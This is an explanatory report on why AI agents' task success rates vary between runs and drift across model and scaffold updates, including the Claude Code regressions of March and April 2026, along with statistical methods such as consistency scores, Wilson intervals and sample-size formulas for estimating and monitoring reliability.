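An agent's total score can stay fairly steady between runs even when the results of many individual tasks change. If p is the success probability on a task, two runs of it end differently with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of a score over 500 fixed tasks is the average of p(1 − p) divided by 500. DeepSWE-preview's standard deviation of 1.5 points in R2E-Gym therefore implies that two repetitions had different outcomes on about a fifth of the tasks, or roughly 100 of the 500, with gains and losses nearly cancelling out in the total. This estimate is rough because ten repetitions don't determine a standard deviation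 precisely.

Pass@5 and pass^5 also show how much varied beneath the averages:

| Configuration | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |

When DeepSWE-preview solved a task once, it had a 45% chance of also solving it in four further runs. For Devstral-2 the chance was 77%. The researchers conclude that better models solve tasks more consistently.

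Other results in the study suggest that the scaffold matters at least as much. In R2E-Gym at temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of tasks in one attempt but 60.3% in at least one of five, the largest gain in the study. In nano-agent, it solved 63.8% in one attempt. R2E-Gym seems to have made the model sometimes fail tasks it could solve. R2E-Gym allowed 100 tool calls per run and nano-agent allowed 500, but the study doesn't establish whether that caused the gap.

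Both scaffolds in the study kept the complete history of each run. Many commercial scaffolds summarize older text to save space, which may add variation that the study didn't measure. The models it tested are also no longer the strongest. Newer models still vary, though by very different amounts. In the tests by Li and colleagues described earlier, GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on a quarter of the tasks and Kimi-K3 on four fifths.

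### A score for consistency

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested a wider range of models, 15 in all, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 sound airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which asks questions that people find easy but that require several steps, such as searching the web and reading files. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the researchers could set it.

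They define outcome consistency on one task as

(2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded, and then average over tasks. The score is 1 if every run ended the same way and 0 if exactly half succeeded. It treats success and failure alike, so an agent that fails every task every time gets a perfect score.

With few runs, the score is too high on average. Five runs can't split evenly, so the lowest possible score for a task is 0.04. If a task's true success probability is 50%, five runs split three to two 62.5% of the time (score 0.04), split four to one 31.25% of the time (0.36), and all agree 6.25% of the time (1). The average score is 0.2, although the true consistency is 0. For K runs, replacing an average score C with (K × C − 1)/(K − 1) removes this bias. A score of 0.6 from five runs then becomes 0.5, which means two runs of a task end the same way 75% of the time.

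By this measure, all 15 models had low consistency. The researchers combined consistency with other measures, such as how well agents coped with rephrased instructions and how accurately they stated their confidence, into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behavior easier, but note that other differences between the benchmarks may also have contributed.

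The group's results page, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives a figure for each of 13 agents. These figures don't seem to follow the formula above. Every one of them matches a whole number of tasks out of 26, which is what one would get by counting the tasks on which all five runs ended the same way. The page may use an older definition, since Rabanser and colleagues mention an error in the formula in an earlier version of their paper. Read as counts, the figures for four of the agents are:

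| Average success rate | Tasks with the same result in all five runs |
|---|---|
| 83.1% | 20 of 26 |
| 78.5% | 13 of 26 |
| 65.4% | 8 of 26 |
| 32.1% | 18 of 26 |

The weakest agent, with an average success rate of 32.1%, was more consistent than the one with a 78.5% success rate. It got the same result in every run on 18 tasks, and it must have failed at least 12 of these every time, because consistently passing more than six would have raised its average above 32.1%. Someone delegating work could use this agent's record to decide which tasks not to give it, but would find few that it does reliably.

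The page also found that agents used a similar mix of actions across runs but varied more in the order. Even the agent with the most similar mix across runs got the same result every time on only 9 of the 26 tasks. In a booking system, one wrong date or amount is enough to fail a run that otherwise follows the usual steps.

### Are smaller models more consistent?

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Princeton's *Key Findings* attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which leaves more room for runs to differ. Consistent failure could also explain some of it, because smaller models fail more tasks, and an agent with almost no chance of completing a task will fail it nearly every time.

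Mustahsan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about GPT-4o and GPT-5, two OpenAI models current in 2025. They ran each model, with web search, 64 times on every GAIA question. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. It is 1 if each task always gives the same result, and 0 if all tasks are equally hard and results differ only by chance.

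On the 26 hardest questions, GPT-4o had an average success rate of 6.6% and an intraclass correlation of 0.30, while GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.63. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 is more capable and more consistent. But their figures imply that two runs by GPT-4o disagreed on only about 9% of questions, because it nearly always failed, while two runs by GPT-5 disagreed on about 18%. The Princeton formula would give GPT-4o about 0.83 and GPT-5 about 0.63, ranking GPT-4o as more consistent.

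For a delegator, the intraclass correlation has a practical advantage, because it gives the chance that an agent will repeat a success on the same task:

chance of a repeat = average rate + intraclass correlation × (1 − average rate).

This comes to 35% for GPT-4o and 79% for GPT-5. After answering a hard question correctly once, GPT-5 was much more likely than GPT-4o to answer it correctly again. The Princeton score combines repeated successes with repeated failures, so it can't show this difference.

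### Would a more capable agent need a separate reliability score?

Until agents are perfectly accurate, consistency is worth measuring separately, because two agents with the same average accuracy can differ in consistency, as agents A and B did. Developers can also find the cause of a failure more easily if it recurs on the same task. An agent can also do well on a benchmark's exact wording and much worse when someone rephrases the request. One objection is that consistency will come with capability, since an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but consider it of little practical use. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as agents improve.

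Across the 13 agents tested on τ-bench, the correlation between average success rate and the number of tasks with consistent results is only about 0.25. It rises to about 0.57 without the weakest agent, which was consistent mainly in failing. Better agents tend to be more consistent in this small sample, but the correlation is too weak to predict an agent's consistency from its success rate.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't always desirable, and advise users to ignore or reweight any measure that conflicts with the purpose of the work. Someone who wants ideas for a product name, for example, would rather get different suggestions each time.

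### Variation concentrates in some tasks

Podivilov and colleagues ran the open model GLM-5.1 in Explyt's own scaffold five times on the same test to see where results varied. They chose a mid-range model so that some tasks would be neither easy nor hopeless for it. The test had 16 programming scenarios, each with a relaxed and a rude simulated user, for 32 test points. Automatic checks decided whether each run passed.

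| Passes in five runs | Test points |
|---|---|
| 5 | 15 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 1 |

The average pass rate was 72.5%. If every test point had been equally likely to pass, about six of the 32 would have passed all five times. Fifteen did, which is good evidence that some points were much easier than others.

The variation affected half the test, although the researchers describe it as concentrated in a small set of unstable points. The overall score varied little. This quality index combines the automatic checks with a language model's ratings on a scale from 0 to 100, and its standard deviation over the five runs was only 0.94. About 60% of the variance in the index came from the automatic checks.

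It is hard to guess in advance which tasks will vary. On GAIA, which sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, Rabanser and colleagues usually found that consistency rose or fell steadily as the tasks got harder, depending on the model. Variation did not usually peak at medium difficulty, where one might expect it to because an agent's chance of success is nearest to 50%. One agent can have mixed results on hard tasks while another fails them all.

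The team can estimate its own agent's consistency by repeating some old tasks, starting each from the original copy of the code. Suppose it picks 50 of its 200 tasks at random, runs each once more with the same configuration, and finds that 10 end differently from the first time. With a disagreement rate d and an average success rate a, the chance that the agent repeats a success is

1 − d/(2a) = 1 − 0.20/1.40 ≈ 86%.

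With only 50 repeats, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from the high seventies to the low nineties. This rate doesn't apply to the discount rule, which the agent has never attempted.

### Failures outside the model

Some variation comes from the software and servers around the model. Podivilov and colleagues found that Kimi K2.6 scored lowest of the 17 configurations they compared. The judge reported malformed tool calls in 20 of the 21 reviews of the model's tool use. The researchers traced these to a fault at OpenRouter, the service they used to access the model. When the calls were well formed, the agent could use the tools. Anyone who saw only the score would have thought the model was bad at coding.

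The same model can also perform differently depending on where it is hosted. GLM-5.1 averaged 67.3 on the quality index when Explyt ran it on its own machines and scored 60.6 through OpenRouter, a gap of about seven standard deviations. However, its pass rate on the automatic checks was higher through OpenRouter, at 80.6% compared with 72.5%. The OpenRouter figures come from a single run and the researchers don't explain the difference, but the gap is a reason to record the provider as part of the agent configuration.

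Other faults occur only when the timing is unlucky. In Explyt's regular tests, two tool calls running at the same time sometimes interfered with each other and crashed the run. The final answers showed little evidence of the interference, and the researchers found it in the record of the agent's actions. That record is a good first place to look when an agent fails a task it normally passes.

Rabanser and colleagues tested how well agents cope with such failures by simulating faults, including timeouts and server errors, in 20% of tool calls. Most models did nearly as well as they had without the faults. But in the researchers' code outline, the software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only about 2% of calls would then reach the agent as failures, so agents may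 not cope as well when tools fail more often than that.

### What reduces variation, and at what cost

The KTH results give little support for lowering the temperature to make an agent more consistent. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in one scaffold and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other, and its scores varied just as much between repetitions. Devstral-2 lost no accuracy, but its scores didn't become steadier either. A team that can set the temperature should compare a few values on its own tasks before moving away from the recommended one.

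Fixing the agent's environment is safer because it doesn't restrict the model. The team can give its test machine enough memory and time, start each run from a clean copy of the code, and automatically retry calls when a server doesn't respond. It can also clarify the instructions, for example by specifying whether the discount applies before or after tax. Changing the scaffold may help too, as it did for Devstral-2, though this creates a new configuration with a different success rate.

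Running an agent several times can raise its success rate if a reliable check can pick out the correct attempt. DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, 18.5 points more than with one attempt, at roughly five times the cost. Shi and colleagues found a smaller gain on their long office tasks, where taking the best of three attempts raised the average score of four models by about eight points on a scale that gives partial credit. The best single-attempt result in their main comparison was 3.8% of tasks fully completed, so most of the failures were not just bad luck.

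A provider could also make its servers do every calculation in the same order, whatever the load. Repeated runs would then be identical at temperature 0, as long as the tools always responded in the same way. This would help engineers reproduce a failure and find its cause, but it wouldn't make the agent any better at the discount rule. Luck would still affect the result, because details that the team has no reason to think important, such as a file name or the phrasing of a sentence in the instructions, could change the agent's first step and the outcome.

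## How logged rates go out of date

An agent's results vary from run to run even when the agent stays the same, and its logged success rate can go out of date when the agent changes. If the team logged its 200 tasks at about ten a week, the oldest results are 20 weeks old. Since then the provider may have replaced the model, the scaffold has probably updated itself many times, and an engineer may have changed a setting. After any of these changes, the older results come from a configuration the team no longer uses. The task mix may also have changed if engineers have begun to delegate harder work.

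The model behind an API name can change without any action by the team. DeepSeek retired its model V4-Flash and began serving a newer one, V4.1-Flash, under the same API name. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares the two models on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified. In the open-source scaffold OpenCode, the old model solved 19 tasks and the new one solved 27 in each of two runs. In mini-SWE-agent, the old model solved 22 and the new one solved 21 in one run and 20 in the other. A team that logged only the API name would have mixed the two models' results without knowing it.

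### New models

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how quickly success rates logged with older models become too low for new ones. Under the constant-hazard model, doubling the 50% horizon replaces the chance of success on every task with its square root. A success rate of 50% rises to 71%, 90% rises to 95%, and 20% rises to 45%. The largest gain is 25 percentage points, on tasks that the old model completed a quarter of the time.

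Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period they cover. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives estimates for several periods, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives one for METR's 80% horizon. The last column shows the constant-hazard model's result for a task that the old AI model had a 50% chance of completing.

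| Estimate | Doubling time | Chance of success after four months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, models since 2024 | 89 days | 76% |
| METR, models since 2023 | 131 days | 70% |
| METR, full series since 2019 | about 196 days | 64% |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4.2 months | 70% |

These estimated gains are probably too large. With the S-shaped curve that METR's figures imply for Claude Opus 4.5, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on a task from 50% to only about 60%. The doubling times also describe the best models available at each date, measured mostly on software tasks. The team's own success rate changes when it switches models, rather than rising with the trend, so until then the old results are as good a guide as they were.

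### Losses behind an average gain

A model that is better on average can still be worse at some tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B's results on each of the 507 business tasks before and after fine-tuning. The average success rate rose in all five kinds of work, but the fine-tuned version did worse on many tasks in each kind.

| Kind of work | Average before and after | Tasks with a higher rate | Tasks with a lower rate | No change |
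|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking support | 47.9% → 62.4% | 69 | 28 | 7 |
| Booking | 53.4% → 62.7% | 62 | 24 | 18 |
| Consulting services | 45.7% → 54.5% | 57 | 30 | 14 |
| Car insurance | 47.9% → 56.5% | 58 | 28 | 14 |
| Retail | 64.0% → 67.9% | 45 | 16 | 37 |

In banking, the average success rate rose by 14.5 points, but the rate fell on more than a quarter of the tasks. Across all five kinds of work, the observed success rate fell on 126 tasks, or 25%.

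Some of these declines are due to chance. With 20 runs of each version, a task near 50% has to move by about 31 points before the change is statistically significant. Only 46 of the 104 banking tasks changed significantly, counting both gains and losses. So the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning harmed 28 banking tasks, but it does show that the average is a poor guide to any single task. If the team cares most about the nightly reconciliation, it has to test the new version on that job.

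### Negative flips

A negative flip is a task that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tried to predict negative flips without knowing the correct answers to the new version's questions. They studied five updates within the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, plus the much larger step from Llama 2 to Llama 3. Average accuracy rose in every case, by 4 to 20 points for the five ordinary updates. But on the programming benchmark HumanEval, each new model failed between 10 and 17 of the 43 to 125 problems that its predecessor had solved.

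They tested signals such as the new model's confidence in its answer and how much the update had changed the probabilities of the answer's words. Confidence worked best for multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while the changes in probability helped more often with code and harder mathematics. Combining signals rarely improved on the best single one.

Part of this success depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly. Among those questions on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, 82% to 85% of comparisons showed lower confidence on a negative flip than on a question the new model still got right. Guessing would give 50%. Across all questions, the figure fell to 59% to 63%, probably because a model is also unsure about questions that both versions get wrong.

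Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. This repaired some negative flips but lost answers that only the new model got right. One of the three cases they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and gave single answers at temperature 0, so the results may not carry over to agents. Computing the signals also requires a model's internal probabilities, which closed commercial models don't expose. For now, a team has to rerun its tasks to find out which ones an update has broken.

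A rerun also produces flips when nothing has changed. If an agent has a 70% chance on a task, it will succeed in one run and fail in the next 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. Only the excess over this background is evidence that the update did harm. For one task,

excess = p_old(1 − p_new) − p_old(1 − p_old) = p_old(p_old − p_new).

A negative flip is a success before an update followed by a failure after it. If the agent's chance of success stays at 70%, negative flips occur 21% of the time. If the update lowers that chance to 40%, they rise to 42%, and if it raises the chance to 80%, they fall to 14%.

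To measure how many tasks would fail on a rerun even without the update, the team needs to rerun its tasks with both the old and new versions. Suppose the old version originally passed 70 of 100 tasks. When the team runs those 70 again, the old version fails 9 and the new version fails 15. The update then accounts for about 6 of the 15 failures. The team should rerun the old version before upgrading, because the provider may later withdraw it.

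Many outcomes can change between runs even when the configuration stays the same. On the 45 hard coding tasks, Liu and Han found that rerunning the same configuration changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, counting changes in both directions. Switching to a different model changed 26%. Without rerunning the old model, the team could have attributed all of those changes to the switch, twice as many as it had caused.

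### Scaffold releases

Scaffolds change much more often than models. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the releases of five open-source coding scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. The scaffolds averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code. Most command-line coding agents update themselves or prompt the user to update, so two log entries from the same week may come from different configurations.

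The researchers tested how these releases affect an agent's success rate by running 35 successive releases of Alibaba's Qwen Code with the same model on the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice per task. The success rate averaged 30.5% and ranged from 23% to 39%, with an early peak and no statistically significant trend. But the number of tokens the agent processed per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. A cost estimate from an old log would therefore have gone out of date faster than the success rate.

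Some of the 35 releases probably were better or worse than others, but by less than the 16-point range in their scores suggests. The researchers attribute the ups and downs to the releases themselves, because 87.7% of tasks ended the same way in both runs. Even with that level of agreement, chance alone gives each release's score a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so the scores of 35 equally good releases would typically span about 10 points.

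Ordinary software tests didn't catch changes like these. One release processed 52% more tokens per task than the previous day's version, with the same success rate, and every code change in it had passed the project's automated checks. Losses were most often associated with changes to the code that communicates with the model or manages its context. A team that reads the release notes could check its agent more carefully after such a change.

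### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. None of them affected the API, so a team using the same Claude models in its own scaffold would have seen no decline from them.

| Change | In effect | Models affected | Measured loss |
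|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | "Slightly lower" results in internal tests |
| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | None given |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because Opus 4.6's reasoning sometimes ran so long that the program seemed to have frozen. Anthropic told users about the change inside the program and let them switch back, but most kept the new default.

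The bug came from an attempt to save money. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, but it kept deleting it on every later turn. The model continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

The instruction to write less set a limit of 25 words for text between tool calls and 100 words for most final answers. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no loss. It found the 3% drop, for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations.

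Anthropic began investigating in early March but didn't resolve the last problem until 20 April. The three changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline, and early complaints were hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its employees' own use reproduced the problems. The bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. It had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of automated tests.

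A team that used Opus 4.6 with the default settings would have gone through five configurations in under seven weeks: medium effort, medium effort with the bug, high effort with the bug, high effort without it, and high effort with the new instruction. All five would have appeared under one heading in a log that recorded only the model's name. Also recording the program's version number and the effort setting would have separated most of them.

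### How much the scaffold matters

Studies disagree about how much a scaffold changes an agent's success rate. Liu and Han cite one comparison in which success rates spanned 23.8 points across six scaffolds with the same models, and another in which they spanned 27.4 points across five scaffolds with a single model. In their own tests, Liu and Han found almost no difference on average. When they ran seven models on 45 hard tasks in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, the scaffolds' average success rates were within 1.5 points of one another. On 445 other tasks, which they ran with four of the models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2). Dan and colleagues likewise attributed a small share of variance to the scaffold.

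Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers connect a scaffold to a benchmark. In the comparison that spanned 27.4 points, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Most of the comparisons also used a single run of each combination, so luck adds to the differences they report. A single run could have misled Liu and Han too. In their first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent was 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap that disappeared when they combined the two runs.

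The choice of scaffold can also have large effects with particular models, which cancel out in the average. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two scaffolds on the 445 tasks, probably because of a limit on the length of each response. When Claude Code reached its limit, it prompted the model to continue. OpenCode didn't, and 34 of its runs ended with a cut-off response; 33 of those failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that the ranking of scaffolds changed with the model and the benchmark, based on more than 52,000 runs on six benchmarks.

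Changing a model's scaffold can change the results on many individual tasks even when the average success rate changes little. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 570 simulated tasks that required gathering evidence before taking an action such as issuing a refund. They ran Qwen3.8-Flash three times per task in Qwen Code and three times in a common scaffold built with Inspect, a tool for evaluating AI systems. If a task counts as solved when at least two of its three runs succeed, the model solved 75 tasks only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect, so the result depended on the scaffold for 134 tasks (23.5%). The average success rates differed by 2.8 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

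Chance accounts for some of the 134 disagreements, because two sets of three runs in the same scaffold would also disagree on some tasks. For chance to explain all of them, the agent would need roughly an even chance of success on nearly half the tasks. On coding tasks, Liu and Han found no sign of disagreements beyond chance. Changing the scaffold altered the outcomes of 13% of the hard tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. With two Qwen models, they also checked whether a scaffold that alone solved a task in one run would do so again in the next. In 12 cases, only one of two scaffolds solved the task in each run. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 of those cases and a different one in the other 7.

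Changing the scaffold can also change how an agent fails. Lin and colleagues tested GLM-5.2 on tasks that required exactly one action. In the ZCode scaffold, it acted too early on 66% of them and failed to act on 1%. In Inspect, it acted too early on 29% and failed to act on 37%. The overall failure rate was nearly the same, but issuing a refund without checking is usually worse than leaving it waiting. A team that changes scaffolds should therefore look at the kinds of failure as well as their number.

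These results suggest that a minor scaffold update is usually a weak reason to discard old results if the model and settings stay the same. Liu and Han also ran Claude Opus 5 in a year-old release of Claude Code, where it solved 34 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 35 or 36 in the current release, and cost less than half as much. With only 45 tasks, this test could have missed a difference of ten points. A team also can't use averages over other models to rule out a large loss with its own, as the cut-off responses in OpenCode show.

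### A changing task mix

A change in the task mix can look like a change in the agent. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of bug fixes and 50% of new features. In one quarter the team gives it 80 fixes and 20 features, and its average success rate is 74%. In the next quarter it gets 40 fixes and 60 features, and the average falls to 62%. The team can check the cause by applying the second quarter's success rates for fixes and features to the first quarter's mix. The result is 74% again, so the whole fall came from the change in mix.

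Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers accepted a growing share of Devin's pull requests in AIDev, a collection of agents' pull requests. The share rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, or about 25 points in all, while the other agents' rates stayed largely flat. During the same period, Devin's work shifted towards new features. Maintainers had merged a smaller share of its bug fixes than of its requests overall, so the shift could explain part of the rise if features replaced fixes. Better versions of Devin or a move to projects that accept more requests could also explain it. Comparing acceptance rates for each kind of work in the early and late weeks would show how much of the rise the shift accounts for.

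An agent's success rate can also stay flat while the agent improves. As people learn what it does well, they may give it harder tasks, and the extra failures can cancel out the improvement. A steady acceptance rate for the other agents in AIDev therefore doesn't show that the products stayed the same, or that an old rate still applies to any particular kind of task.

### Versions, fixed tasks and age weights

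The most direct remedy is to group the logged runs by their recorded configuration. But if the team runs ten tasks a week and the scaffold has ten releases a week, a separate group for every release would contain only about one task, which is too few. The team could instead treat minor scaffold updates as one configuration and start a new group when the model, the effort setting or the scaffold's handling of context changes. It could also turn off automatic updates and upgrade once a month, though it would then wait longer for fixes.

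After each upgrade, the team can rerun a fixed set of old tasks, so that a change in the success rate can't be due to a different mix of tasks. The tasks should also cover the ways people use the agent. If every test starts a fresh session, repeated runs will still miss a bug like the one in Claude Code, which occurred only after a session had been idle for an hour.

Versions and fixed tasks don't help with gradual changes that nobody recorded. For these, the team can give older results less weight. With a half-life of four weeks, a result from this week counts fully, one from four weeks ago counts half, and one from eight weeks ago counts a quarter. The usual measure of how much evidence remains is the effective number of tasks, which is the number of equally weighted tasks that would give the same sampling error:

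effective tasks = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For a long log with n tasks a week, the effective number of tasks is n(1 + r)/(1 − r), where r is the factor by which a task's weight shrinks each week. With a four-week half-life, r = 2^(−1/4) ≈ 0.841, so a log with ten tasks a week has about 116 effective tasks. The table compares three half-lives.

| Half-life | Effective tasks | Standard error at a 70% success rate | Weight on new results four weeks after a change |
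|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 58 | 6.0 points | 75% |
| 4 weeks | 116 | 4.3 points | 50% |
| 8 weeks | 231 | 3.0 points | 29% |

When logged results are weighted by age, a shorter half-life lets the estimate follow changes sooner but makes it noisier. If an update lowers the true success rate from 80% to 70%, an estimate with a four-week half-life will still be about 75% four weeks later. Age weighting also discounts old results when nothing has changed, and just after a big update it still gives most of the weight to the old agent's results. It therefore suits slow changes in the task mix better than a known change of model.

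### How many runs it takes to detect a change

Small losses are hard to see in an ordinary log. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the team needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs of each version. Running both versions on the same tasks reduces the number, because differences in difficulty cancel out and only the tasks whose outcome changes add noise. If f is the share of tasks whose outcome changes, the number is roughly 7.85 × f / (p₁ − p₂)². The last column uses 14% for f, which is what Liu and Han found in their first round of scaffold changes. Their more exact test needs slightly more tasks.

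| Fall in success rate | Runs per version on different tasks | Runs per version on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 77% | 2,900 | 1,200 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,100 | 440 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 110 |

At ten tasks a week, the team would need 29 weeks of results from the new version to detect a ten-point fall, and more than five years to detect a three-point fall. The scaffold would have changed many times by then. The ordinary log is therefore useful for estimating the success rate but of little use for detecting a fall promptly.

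A fixed set of tasks gives faster answers. The team could run 60 tasks five times each with both versions, or 300 runs per version, to detect a change of about six points in the average success rate on those tasks. Running about 50 tasks once each would reveal only a severe loss. Liu and Han calculate that with their 45 tasks, even a 13-point difference would go undetected half the time. If the team tests 20 harmless updates at the 5% level, on average one will look harmful or helpful by chance, so the team should repeat the runs before going back to an old version.

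### Using an old version's record for its replacement

Right after an upgrade, the team has few results from the new version, so it could combine them with the old version's results using the partial-pooling formula. Suppose the old version succeeded 70% of the time and the new one has succeeded on six of its first ten tasks. If the old rate counts as 20 tasks, the estimate is (14 + 6)/30, or 67%. If it counts as five, the estimate is 63%. The smaller weight makes more sense after a change of model, and the larger one after a minor scaffold update.

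Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2020) proved in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* that using beliefs about the old software as the starting point for assessing the new software can give an estimate that is too optimistic once the new software has passed some tests. This can happen even if the assessor is certain that the new software is more reliable.

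For example, suppose the team thinks the old agent's success rate was equally likely to be 99% or 70%. The new agent's rate is 99% if the old agent's was 99%, and 90% if the old agent's was 70%. The new agent then succeeds on its first ten tasks.

If the team relies on its beliefs about the old agent, it assumes the success rate is either 99% or 70%. An agent with a 70% success rate would pass ten tasks in a row only about 3% of the time, so ten passes nearly rule out that rate, and the team estimates a 1.9% chance of failure on the next task. But the new agent's success rate is either 99% or 90%. An agent with a 90% success rate would pass ten in a row 35% of the time, so that rate remains quite possible, and the correct estimate is 3.5%, almost twice as high. A short run of successes is weaker evidence against a mediocre agent than against a bad one, so the team can underestimate the risk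 of failure if an upgrade has turned a bad agent into a mediocre one.

Littlewood and colleagues therefore recommend combining the old system's record with an explicit statement of how confident the assessor is that the new system is better. The team can write down several assumptions about how much better the new version might be in the cases where the old one was weak, and work out the estimate under each. If the estimates differ widely, the team needs more results from the new version before it reviews the agent's work less closely.

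## From the record to a forecast and a review decision

The team initially estimates that the discount rule has a 58% chance of success, based on partial pooling of its eight billing tasks with 100 other features. Before acting on that estimate, the team needs to know how far off it could be and whether anything about this task should raise or lower it. The team can then compare the cost of a review with the losses the review would prevent.

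### How sure a success rate is

The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works well for 140 successes in 200 tasks, but poorly when the log has few tasks or the rate is near 0% or 100%. With 30 successes in 30 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%, as if the agent could never fail.

The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids this problem. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one, where the standard error comes from the true rate instead of the observed rate. For an observed rate p in n tasks, the ends of the interval are

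(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

| Record | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 140 successes in 200 tasks | 64% to 76% | 63% to 76% |
| 3 successes in 8 tasks | 4% to 71% | 14% to 69% |
| 30 successes in 30 tasks | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |

An upper limit on the failure rate is simpler to calculate when the log contains no failures. An agent that fails with probability q succeeds 30 times in a row with probability (1 − q)^30, which drops to 5% when q is 9.5%. So after 30 successes in 30 tasks, the team can say with 95% confidence only that the agent fails less than about 10% of the time. (The Wilson interval gives 11% because it also allows for error in the other direction.) After n successes without a failure, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n.

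To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the team would need 299 tasks without a failure, or 473 with one failure. Even an agent with a failure rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 tasks without a failure. At ten tasks a week, the test would also take 30 weeks, and the agent would probably have changed by then.

These limits assume that the tasks are independent and resemble the agent's future work, and that the grader detects every failure. If the grader misses half of all failures, 30 passes in a row show only that the true failure rate is below about 19%.

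### More tasks or more runs

Repeated runs of one task can't replace new tasks in these calculations, because they reduce the random variation within each task but not the error from sampling only a few tasks. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation, 20 tasks with 20 runs each gave a standard error of 7.3 points, and even unlimited further runs of the same tasks would have lowered it only to about 7.1 points. The table compares four ways of allocating 400 runs, using the simulation's estimates.

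| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 7.3 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.4 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.7 points |
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |

Repeats can add even less in real coding work. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analyzed 147,002 public records of coding runs by four combinations of model and scaffold. The intraclass correlation was between 0.71 and 0.82, so most of the variation in outcomes came from differences between tasks. If this correlation is r, N runs of one task provide as much information about the agent's average as N/(1 + (N − 1)r) different tasks. With r at 0.8, twenty runs of one task provide as much information as about 1.2 different tasks, and more runs can't raise that figure above 1.25.

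Extra runs can still make sense if tasks are expensive to prepare. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per task is

N = √((1 − r)/r × cost of preparing a task / cost of a run).

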